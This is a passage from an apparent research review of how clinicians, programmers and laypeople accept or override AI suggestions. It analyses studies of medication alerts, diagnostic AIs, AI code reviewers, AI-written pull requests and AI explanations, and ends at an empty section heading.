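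Prescribers respond very differently to some rarer alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a record of using such drugs before, but only 4% when the patient did not. They overrode 30% of the warnings for patients with the slowest breakdown and 39% for those with moderately slow breakdown.

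These prescribers were clearly responding to something about the patient, but it's less clear that it was good evidence. Nobody judged the overrides, and past tolerance was a poor reason for ignoring kidney alerts. The difference may partly reflect specialty. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%, and rheumatologists presumably see more patients who already take these drugs.

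Some overrides postpone a decision until there is more evidence. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that primary care physicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 60% of the time. In nearly two-thirds of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement or review the chart. If they did, they were checking the evidence before deciding. But they may not have, since some clinicians who promised to monitor drug interactions did not do so.

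### Ear images and clinical experience

Unlike medication alerts, AI systems that suggest diagnoses learn from data and are often right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with an AI's suggestion on screen. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 images.

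The AI's suggestion differed from the doctor's first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 cases. Doctors accepted the suggestion in 79.2% of those cases. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

The AI was right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, so the low figure for rejections does not show that doctors were bad at spotting errors. The AI's five errors produced 65 wrong suggestions across the 13 doctors. Doctors accepted 16 of these and rejected another 33 in favor of the right answer. The other 16 either matched the doctor's first diagnosis or led the doctor to a different wrong answer. Based on the published counts, when doctors and the AI disagreed, doctors overrode an estimated 67% to 75% of its wrong suggestions and 13% to 16% of its right ones.

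The last two rows of the table apply the same calculation to each group.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Contradicting suggestions accepted | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
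| Wrong suggestions overridden | 85–87% | 74–80% | 47–64% |
| Right suggestions overridden | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |

Professors were the best at diagnosis without the AI and caught the largest share of its errors. But they overrode correct suggestions most often, and with the AI they did worse than the senior residents. Junior residents had the most to gain from accepting the AI's advice, yet they overrode more correct suggestions and fewer wrong ones than the senior residents did. All three groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

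These estimates rest on very few wrong suggestions. The professors saw at most 15 between them, all from the same five images. The researchers also excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably removed many hard cases.

The three-month gap also makes it harder to tell which changes were due to the AI. Doctors changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, but in 33 of these cases the AI's suggestion matched the original diagnosis, so it can't explain the change. The doctors may have seen the image differently the second time. Some apparent acceptances of the AI's advice could have the same cause.

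The three months between the two readings may also have made doctors more willing to follow the AI, since few would remember their first diagnosis, let alone defend it. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in videos of the esophagus, first unaided and then with AI. Endoscopists who had made a mistake that the AI could correct kept their own answer 64% of the time, while those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept theirs 71% of the time. They mostly stuck to their first answers, and did so only slightly more often when they were right. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, they often said only that it "did not feel right".

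Wrong advice misled experts about as often as it misled the others, in 5 of the 18 cases where they had been right at first (28%) compared with 15 of 52 (29%). When the AI was right, experts corrected fewer of their own mistakes than the others did (28% compared with 38%). There were only four experts, but the ear professors were also slow to accept good advice.

### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong suggestions

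In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians online. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost 10 points.

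Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. These figures include 50 cases in which participants with a 45-second limit recorded no answer, which the researchers counted as rejections. Excluding these cases raises acceptance of wrong recommendations to 51.7% and lowers rejection of right ones to 13.2%. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations barely changes, from 34 to 35 percentage points.

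Because the points for each kind of mistake were equal and the AI was wrong slightly more often than right, the evidence threshold was just below 1. Participants should have rejected any recommendation that looked slightly more likely to be wrong than right. By the usual signal detection formula, people with their sensitivity (a *d*′ of about 1) would have done best by overriding about 72% of the wrong recommendations and 35% of the right ones. Their tendency to accept recommendations did little harm, since overriding at those rates would have raised their share of correct decisions only from 66% to 69%. They also could not have known at the start how often the AI would be wrong, and its first four recommendations were right.

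Participants rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was right. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for other differences. The gap was wider among those with more than ten years of experience. So participants often sensed a problem, but they did not always reject the recommendations they trusted less. Many of them would also not normally diagnose patients. There was no group that worked without AI, so it's impossible to tell how many would have chosen the same wrong diagnosis alone.

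### When the AI's suggestion was hidden

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate that number. They had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients on difficult cases, while an AI assistant listened and proposed diagnoses. The physician could see its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the researchers recorded the suggestions without showing them to the physician.

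When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, physicians ranked that diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where they could not. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37). This is not statistically significant, and the true effect could be zero or very large.

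In the visible group, physicians matched the AI's errors 57% of the time. The hidden group's results suggest that physicians would have made the same errors about 40% of the time anyway, so the AI accounts for the other 17 points, or about three in ten of the matching errors. Without the hidden group, all of the matching errors would have been attributed to the AI. Out of every 100 physicians who saw a wrong suggestion, about 60 would not have made the same error alone, and the AI misled roughly 17 of those 60, or 28%.

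The same calculation for right suggestions suggests that physicians were more likely to accept right suggestions than wrong ones. They put the AI's right diagnosis first in 82% of consultations when they could see it and in 64% when they could not. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, but fewer physicians had a reason to switch when it was right: 36 in 100 would have missed the AI's right diagnosis, while 60 in 100 would have avoided its wrong one. Of the physicians who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, about half switched to its diagnosis when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. The gap is about 22 points, though with samples this small it could easily be much larger or smaller.

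The hidden group is an imperfect comparison because the AI's only input was the conversation between physician and patient. A physician who pursued a wrong idea could lead the AI to the same wrong diagnosis, even when its suggestions were hidden. When the suggestions were visible, the AI's prompts could also change which questions the physician asked, and therefore which errors the AI made. Randomization made the two sets of consultations comparable, but not necessarily the subsets in which the AI was wrong.

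Shared errors are also common in the esophagus study. The AI was wrong in 154 decisions, and endoscopists ended up wrong in 99 of them. In 79 of those 99, the endoscopist had already been wrong before seeing the AI's answer. A study without unaided answers would count all 99 as overreliance, a rate of 64%.

Subtracting 40 points from every study that lacks an unaided group would be a mistake. An AI's own errors tend to fall on cases that also mislead physicians, but Choudhury and colleagues planted theirs, and fewer nurses may have made those errors unaided. The 50% they report is compatible with an unaided error rate of either 40% or 10%. If the rate was 40%, the AI misled only about one in six of the remaining nurses, but if it was 10%, the AI misled nearly half of them.

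Physicians with the AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for physicians without it. The gain came mostly from hard cases and from physicians who did worse without the AI. In the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did better alone. Part of this pattern is probably an artifact, because the researchers measured difficulty and ability from the unaided consultations. A case that went badly without AI by chance counted as hard and then seemed to benefit from AI.

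### Which explanation fits

Prescribers reject most medication alerts, including many that are right, which is evidence against the idea that suggestions replace judgment. Cusacovich and colleagues gave the idea a fairer test by showing people a suggestion before they had made up their minds. Errors matching the suggestion rose, as the idea predicts, but the rise could be due to chance. The esophagus study fits better with people keeping their own first answers.

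Alert fatigue fits the view that people go by what they believe a system is good at. Prescribers who have learned that most alerts are unhelpful may assume the same of kidney alerts, even though those are often useful. They have little chance to find this out, because kidney alerts made up only 2% of alerts in the clinics Cho and colleagues studied, and the prescribers who received any saw an average of seven in three years. But a general distrust of alerts can't explain why prescribers in the same clinics overrode only 29% of duplicate-drug alerts.

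Effort may explain that difference. A prescriber can confirm a duplicate by glancing at the medication list and fix it by deleting a line, but a kidney alert may require looking up test results and choosing another drug. This is a guess, because nobody timed either task.

The ear study most clearly supports the view that people weigh evidence. Doctors could check the AI's suggestions by looking at the image, and they overrode far more of the wrong suggestions than the right ones. They took a median of three seconds per image both with and without the AI, so they can't have done much extra checking. The professors' results only partly fit this view. Their better knowledge of ears explains why they caught more of the AI's errors, but it should also have helped them recognize when the AI was right. Their reluctance to accept right suggestions suggests that they had a low opinion of the AI or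 were very confident in their own judgment, but the researchers didn't ask about either.

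## Which AI suggestions do programmers reject, and what evidence do they ask for?

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which shows the old and new lines together. Automated tests usually run first. They run the program on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a pass rules out only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Other people on the project then review the change by reading it, commenting on particular lines and deciding whether to merge it into the main code.

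Some AI tools review people's pull requests and post comments, which the programmer can act on or ignore. Others, known as coding agents, write the change and submit it for people to review. Much of this happens in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so researchers can study far more decisions than in medicine. The decisions are harder to interpret, though, because a programmer may reject a comment that is correct but unwanted.

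### Wrong suggestions and unwanted ones

Developers sometimes reject an AI reviewer's comment even when they don't think it is mistaken. CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, once advised a developer to add error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the team intended none during the prototype phase. In another project, the developer did think CodeRabbit was mistaken. It had warned that code for loading pages could loop forever, and the developer explained that this could not happen because the server decides whether there is another page to load.

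In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, including these, from 239 projects. A developer had replied to each comment. The researchers sorted 297 by hand and the rest with a language model whose labels mostly matched their own. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, called in a colleague to discuss 7.3% and rejected 56.3%.

The table separates comments on function, which are about faults that could make the program fail, from comments on maintainability, which are about how easy the code is to understand and change.

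| Developer's response | Function (23,581 comments) | Maintainability (7,492 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Discussed with a colleague | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected because it clashed with the developer's practices | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| All rejections | 56.2% | 56.7% |

Developers rejected comments about how the code works with other software, such as a library or a database, almost as often as comments that proposed a different approach to the problem, but for different reasons. As with medication alerts, the rejection rate alone doesn't show this difference. Comments about other software were the most likely of the common types to be rejected as invalid (40.8%), while those proposing a different approach were the most likely to clash with the developer's practices (34.7%).

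The "invalid" category also includes suggestions that were not mistakes. Among all 17,500 rejections, developers said that the problem did not exist in 43.3%, that the suggestion fell outside the purpose of the pull request in 10.0%, and that someone had already dealt with the problem in 4.7%. A suggestion outside the purpose of the pull request may still be correct. Developers therefore attributed fewer than half of the rejections to a mistake by the AI.

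The developers may also have been wrong. Nobody checked their replies against the code, so if a developer dismissed a real bug as a false alarm, these figures count that as catching an AI error. Nobody checked the accepted comments either. The study therefore shows the reasons developers gave, but not whether they relied on the AI too much or too little.

The sorting rule probably inflates the number of rejections as well. Lin and colleagues told the language model to count every reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment or called in another person, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit what it meant could be counted as a rejection.

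A bigger problem is that developers replied to only about 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit posted in these projects. They may have fixed some of the problems raised in the other comments without replying, and ignored the rest. The 56.3% is therefore not an override rate for all of CodeRabbit's comments. People may be more likely to reply when they disagree, or when they want to tell colleagues why they left the code alone.

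Some of the categories are also very small. Lin and colleagues see an opportunity in comments on naming, visual layout and testing, but these categories contain only five, eight and eight comments. Developers accepted three of the naming comments (60.0%), five of the visual layout comments (62.5%) and seven of the testing comments (87.5%).

Lin and colleagues trace 43.4% of the false alarms to a misreading of the code under review and 43.0% to a poor understanding of how the whole system was meant to work. A careful reader could catch a misreading by checking the code on the screen, but catching a misunderstanding of the system often takes knowledge that isn't there and that the developer who built the system is likely to have. This may partly explain why developers reject so many comments on function, where the evidence view would otherwise predict caution about dismissing a possible bug.

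From September 2023 to September 2025, the share of AI comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among the comments they rejected, the share they called invalid fell by about 0.3 points a month, and the share that clashed with their practices rose by about the same amount. If this continues, rejection rates will become a worse measure of how often the AI is wrong.

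### What counts as accepting a suggestion

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance by changes to the code in 300 projects, rather than by replies. They studied comments that included replacement code, which a programmer can apply with a click. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change left the same line more similar to the suggested code than to the original, and that change was still there in the merged version.

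| Subject of the suggestion | AI suggestions | Adopted, from AI | Adopted, from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements to the code | 53,501 | 16.8% | 59.2% |
| Defects | 33,019 | 16.7% | 53.7% |
| Testing | 833 | 7.6% | Too few to report |
| Effects on the wider system | 658 | 6.5% | Too few to report |
| All suggestions | 88,011 | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Programmers again treated the two largest categories alike. They adopted fewer than half as many of the AI's suggestions about testing and wider effects, possibly because these were worse or harder to check. To judge a warning about the wider system, a programmer has to look beyond the lines in front of them. But the way the study measured adoption may explain part of the gap. The best response to such a warning may be to change code somewhere else, and the study would then count the suggestion as not adopted.

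Zhong and colleagues examined why programmers did not adopt AI suggestions in 383 cases where someone had replied to the suggestion. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem in another way, and in 11.2%, the programmer reported fixing it, but the researchers found no matching change. In these two groups, which together make up roughly a third of cases, the programmer seems to have agreed that there was a problem and rejected only the proposed solution. A single count of rejections does not separate disagreement about the problem from disagreement about the solution. Another 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary or dealt with something already handled, and 10.2% conflicted with the programmer's preferred style or method.

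These cases may not be typical, since at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. It is not known why programmers did not adopt most of the other suggestions, or whether they read them.

The 40-point gap between human and AI suggestions is also weak evidence of distrust in AI. AI reviewers included replacement code in 56.6% of the conversations they started, compared with 20.8% for human reviewers, who may have saved replacement code for cases with an obvious fix. Human reviewers can usually hold up a merge until the code's author responds, but the author can ignore an AI reviewer.

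An earlier study found even less response to AI comments. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), language models judged that later changes had dealt with 60% of human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from four AI tools, depending on the tool. Most of these tools ran on models that are now long out of date. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool made no specific suggestion, so programmers had nothing to accept. Tools that commented on particular lines did better than those that commented on a whole file, but about half of the files that the line-level tools commented on did not change again before the merge.

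At the other extreme, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* that developers resolved most of the comments that AI agents left in 341 Python projects. A comment counts as resolved when someone marks its discussion as settled on GitHub, which they can do without changing any code. Unresolved comments are ambiguous too. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that the researchers read, the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Fixed" or "Done".

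| Study | What counts as acceptance | Rate for AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as settled | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool |

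The studies cover different tools, projects and years, so their definitions do not explain all of the variation in rejection rates. But a rejection rate means little unless the reader knows which comments the researchers counted and what they treated as acceptance.

Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments with ready-to-apply code and 64.6% of those without it. Ready-made code saves developers from writing a fix but does not necessarily make the fix easier to check, so it could raise acceptance of wrong suggestions as well as right ones. The study has no measure of correctness that could test this possibility.

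### Who rejects for design reasons

Developers need to know a project's design to reject a suggestion because it conflicts with that design. Cynthia and colleagues compared each project's core developers, the most active fifth, with the rest. Of the 112 unresolved discussions in which someone defended the existing code as intentional, 81 (72%) involved a core developer. Rejections of suggestions as incorrect were split almost evenly, with 32 from core developers and 35 from the others.

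The 72% exaggerates the difference, because core developers took part in 284 of the 470 discussions. The paper's own summary goes further and reports that they rejected over 72% of comments for design reasons, which is a misreading of the same figure. Rates within each group make a fairer comparison:

| Reason given in unresolved discussions | Core developers (284) | Other developers (186) |
|---|---|---|
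| The existing code was intentional | 29% | 17% |
| The suggestion was incorrect | 11% | 19% |

One explanation is that anyone who reads the code closely can spot a factual mistake, but core developers also know why the code was written that way. In one project, an AI agent flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behavior. Someone new to the project might have changed it. If so, both the evidence needed to reject a suggestion and who has that evidence depend on the type of suggestion.

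Differences in authority could produce the same pattern. A core developer can declare a design choice final, while a newcomer may find it safer to argue that the AI made a mistake. The researchers also had few replies to study, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any.

### What reviewers say they need

In all of these studies, an AI commented on code. When an AI writes the code, a reviewer has to decide whether to accept it into the project. The most direct evidence on what reviewers require is a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). It covered 239 people with experience of code review, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight types of change without asking for further explanation, assuming it had passed the automated tests. The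 table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to preserve behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
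| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The type of change matters far more than who wrote it. Respondents were about ten times as willing to accept a person's code cleanup without close review as the same person's security code, and they ranked types of change in almost the same order when AI wrote them. A higher evidence threshold for riskier changes can explain this pattern, since a mistake in security code does more harm than one in a comment or a variable name. The pattern is just as strong for human authors, so it can't come from a belief that AI is good at some tasks and bad at others.

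Passing tests is also stronger evidence for some changes than for others. Suppose that 20% of changes are faulty before testing and that every sound change passes. If tests let through 10% of faulty cleanups, only about 2% of the cleanups that pass are faulty. If they let through 60% of faulty refactorings, 13% of the refactorings that pass are faulty. Refactoring reorganizes code without changing what it does, and it is hard to test that nothing has changed because an overlooked side effect is also likely to lack a test.

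Refactoring also shows the largest gap between human and AI authors, at nearly 33 percentage points. Reviewers who can't verify that behavior is unchanged may rely on the author to have understood the old code, and with AI they may not know whether anyone did. One respondent said that with human work "it is easy to infer the thought process". If this explains the gap, reviewers of AI code lack evidence they would have with a human author. But reviewers may simply believe that AI is bad at refactoring. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because Rahman and colleagues do not report how often respondents thought AI got each type of change wrong.

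The gaps at the bottom of the table are small partly because so few respondents would accept such code from anyone that the share accepting it had little room to fall. For code that runs several tasks at once, that share fell by less than one percentage point, yet 49% of respondents rated the AI's version lower than the person's and only 6% rated it higher. Security is the real exception, since 78% rated both versions the same.

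The survey may overstate the gaps between human and AI authors. Respondents always answered about human-written changes first, so they could see that the researchers wanted a comparison, and the AI version put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The differences between types of change are more reliable because they appear for both human-written and AI-written changes. However, respondents reported only what they would do, and as volunteers they may hold stronger opinions than most reviewers. Wanting an explanation before accepting a change is also not the same as rejecting it.

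### Evidence matched to the change

Programmers were asked for one team rule that would improve the handling of AI-written pull requests. A third of those who gave a usable answer wanted evidence suited to the type of change instead of a general requirement for tests. Their proposals, and related ones about who should approve risky changes, were often very specific.

| Type of change | What respondents would require |
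|---|---|
| Database queries and migrations | The database's own plan for running the query, the size of the table used as a sample, and a note on how to undo the change |
| Accessibility | Evidence from a screen reader or from the browser's record of what such a reader would find |
| Refactoring | A narrow, mechanical change, with larger ones split into stages |
| Login, permissions and passwords | Review by the person responsible for that part of the system |
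| Wording for users in sensitive areas | Approval from the product or legal team |

Several of these requirements save the reviewer time. A reviewer can read a database's plan in a minute but might need an hour to set up the database and produce one. That work moves to the person who submitted the change, which is what many respondents wanted. One complained of being treated as "a human debugger" for someone else's bot. The requirements in the last two rows instead send the decision to someone who already knows enough to judge it.

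Respondents also gave more weight to evidence that takes some understanding to produce than to evidence that AI can easily produce. When a newcomer submits AI-written code, 82% said a professional response to feedback would strongly influence them, and 81% said the same of convincing evidence of testing. Only 23% gave that much weight to an active GitHub profile. But tests written by an AI may count for little. One reviewer had begun to examine them closely instead of glancing over them, because they often made the coverage look perfect while missing important cases.

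Many reviewers set a pull request aside before weighing the evidence. About 65% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a pull request. About half said the same about very large changes that hadn't been split up, and about half said it about changes to the program's behavior that came without tests. All of these problems make a change more work to check.

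A reviewer who doesn't want to check a pull request can leave it unmerged, and a programmer who doesn't want to check an AI's comment can leave the code as it is. Because people can reject these suggestions by doing nothing, they reject more of them, both right and wrong, when checking takes more effort. The effect was the opposite in the maze experiments, where people had to give some answer. The effort of checking may explain why many AI comments get no response, although none of these studies measured how long a check took.

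### What reviewers merged

If reviewers are as careful with security code as the survey suggests, they should catch an unusually large share of flawed changes to it. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They selected 675 security-related pull requests from more than 33,000 that AI agents had submitted by August 2025. They then ran Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after the change, and kept only the new alerts.

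Reviewers had merged 354 of the pull requests and closed 219 without merging them, while 102 were still open. Adding up the published figures for the five agents gives the following:

| | New security alert | No new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 51 | 303 |
| Rejected | 29 | 190 |
| Still open | 24 | 78 |

Among the pull requests that reviewers had decided on, they rejected 36% of those with a new alert and 39% of those without one, so by this measure they were no more likely to reject flawed changes. They may have left some flawed changes open because they had doubts, but counting every open pull request as a rejection gives 51% with a new alert and 47% without, a difference of only four percentage points.

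Some alerts on merged changes were for serious kinds of vulnerability, including command injection, which can let an attacker run commands on the machine, and path traversal, which can expose restricted files. Scanners such as Semgrep run automatically, so reviewers could have found these alerts with little effort. They either did not run one or saw the alerts and dismissed them.

Reviewers may sometimes have been right to dismiss the alerts. An alert doesn't prove that the code has an exploitable flaw, and Semgrep misses other flaws. If many of the alerts were false and many of the unflagged changes had flaws, reviewers could have been much better at telling good changes from bad than the table suggests. The number of alerts may also matter more than whether there are any. Reviewers rejected one pull request that had 109.

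Here too, a rejection is poor evidence that the suggestion was wrong, because reviewers seldom cite a flaw. They gave no explanation for 38.8% of the rejected pull requests, and another 12.3% were closed after inactivity, often automatically. Only 10.5% were rejected because they introduced bugs or broke something other code relied on, and 1.8% because the reviewer distrusted AI-written code.

The survey respondents may still have described themselves accurately. They were probably not the same people as the GitHub reviewers, and they were reluctant to accept changes that came without further explanation. The reviewers may have asked for an explanation and received a good one before they merged. Still, the merged changes show that a general reluctance to accept security code doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch its flaws.

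Including the kinds of evidence that respondents asked for did not clearly make a change more likely to be merged either. After adjustment for other features of the project and the pull request, pull requests with test code had about half the odds of being merged compared with those without. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that AI-written tests may be unconvincing, which fits the reviewer who had begun to examine them closely. But agents may also add tests mainly to harder changes, which reviewers would be less likely to merge anyway. Of the agents' notes that explained both what had changed and why, 46% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58% of the less complete notes. Much of that gap arises because one agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote mostly incomplete notes and still had about 85% of its pull requests merged.

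## Does evidence shown with a suggestion help people reject wrong ones?

Many programmers want evidence suited to the change before they accept AI-written code. AI systems in other fields already show evidence such as explanations, links to sources and confidence scores. Seeing more evidence should lead people to accept more right suggestions and fewer wrong ones if they weigh it, but it may lead them to accept more of both if they tend to defer to the AI.

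Under the override rule, evidence matters only if it appears at different rates with right and wrong suggestions. Suppose an AI can write a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has an *L* of 1 and should not affect the decision to override. Now suppose the AI instead links to a document that fails to support 10% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A reader who opens the document and finds no support has evidence with an *L* of 7. If overriding a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, that is enough to override an AI that is right 70% of the time, but not one that is right 95% of the time.

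People can become more accurate without getting better at spotting the AI's errors. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict judged 61.8% of listings correctly. Another group also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and judged 66.9% correctly. But the AI was right on 75% of listings, so people could raise their scores just by following it more often. The second group overrode fewer right verdicts (23% compared with 32%) and fewer wrong ones (35% compared with 44%). The gap between these two override rates, which measures how well people told wrong verdicts from right ones, was about 12 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second.

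### Explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 participants in their analysis each saw the grades, debts and family background of 15 students. For each student, they made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants got no explanation, while others saw colored highlights, a bar chart or text showing how much each fact had counted toward the suggestion.

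The table covers cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice.

| Participants who switched to the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience who read text explanations switched to wrong suggestions nearly as often as to right ones. People with AI experience did better with text, but with bar charts they switched to wrong suggestions more often than to right ones.

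The researchers described these subgroup figures without testing them, and the text figures come from only 74 people in total. The text and bar-chart explanations came from a second round that used a different AI, so comparing them with no explanation also means comparing two AIs.

Many participants didn't read the explanations closely. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. But the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Even careful readers would have found little to check in the explanations, because knowing that low grades counted heavily toward a prediction doesn't reveal whether the student dropped out.

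In the car-price experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance. The two effects did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation in a larger experiment. Each of 623 people without medical training looked at 12 images of skin marks and judged whether each mark was a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and most people also saw one of the three kinds of explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from their unaided answers, in percentage points.

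| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also show how much more often people gave the AI's answer. Every kind of explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong predictions. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong.

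Written explanations still produced the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the effects held for a less accurate AI, adding a written explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made a similar point in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

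Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople followed written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was larger when the explanations were poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, so a reader could see some asymmetry in the image and feel reassured without having checked the diagnosis.

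### Expertise in judging explanations

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin condition in each image, listing up to three diagnoses. Wrong AI suggestions changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points, whichever explanation they saw.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu of Columbia University, offers a reason for the physicians' resistance. He says experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. This fits the override rule. A physician who knows how often harmless moles are asymmetrical can tell that asymmetry alone is weak evidence of melanoma, but a layperson has to rely on the explanation to judge how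 much asymmetry matters.

However, the accuracy figures only weakly support this account. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to lose. The laypeople started at about 70% and lost 21 points when given written explanations, or roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians lost the same share, their accuracy would fall by only about 3.5 points, which the study could easily have missed. The accuracy figure also would not change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

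The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, has a similar weakness. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts people as deferential if they would have misdiagnosed the few cases the AI got wrong even without seeing its suggestions. The share may have been higher among students because they knew less about skin disease.

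Physicians gained the least from written explanations. Their first diagnosis was right about 26 percentage points more often with the prediction alone than without AI, and about 18 points more often with a written explanation, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which may have helped them recognize when they were likely to be wrong.

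Explanations may help dermatologists a little more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. The average gain could have come from following a good AI more often, without getting better at catching its errors.

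### Sources and contradictions

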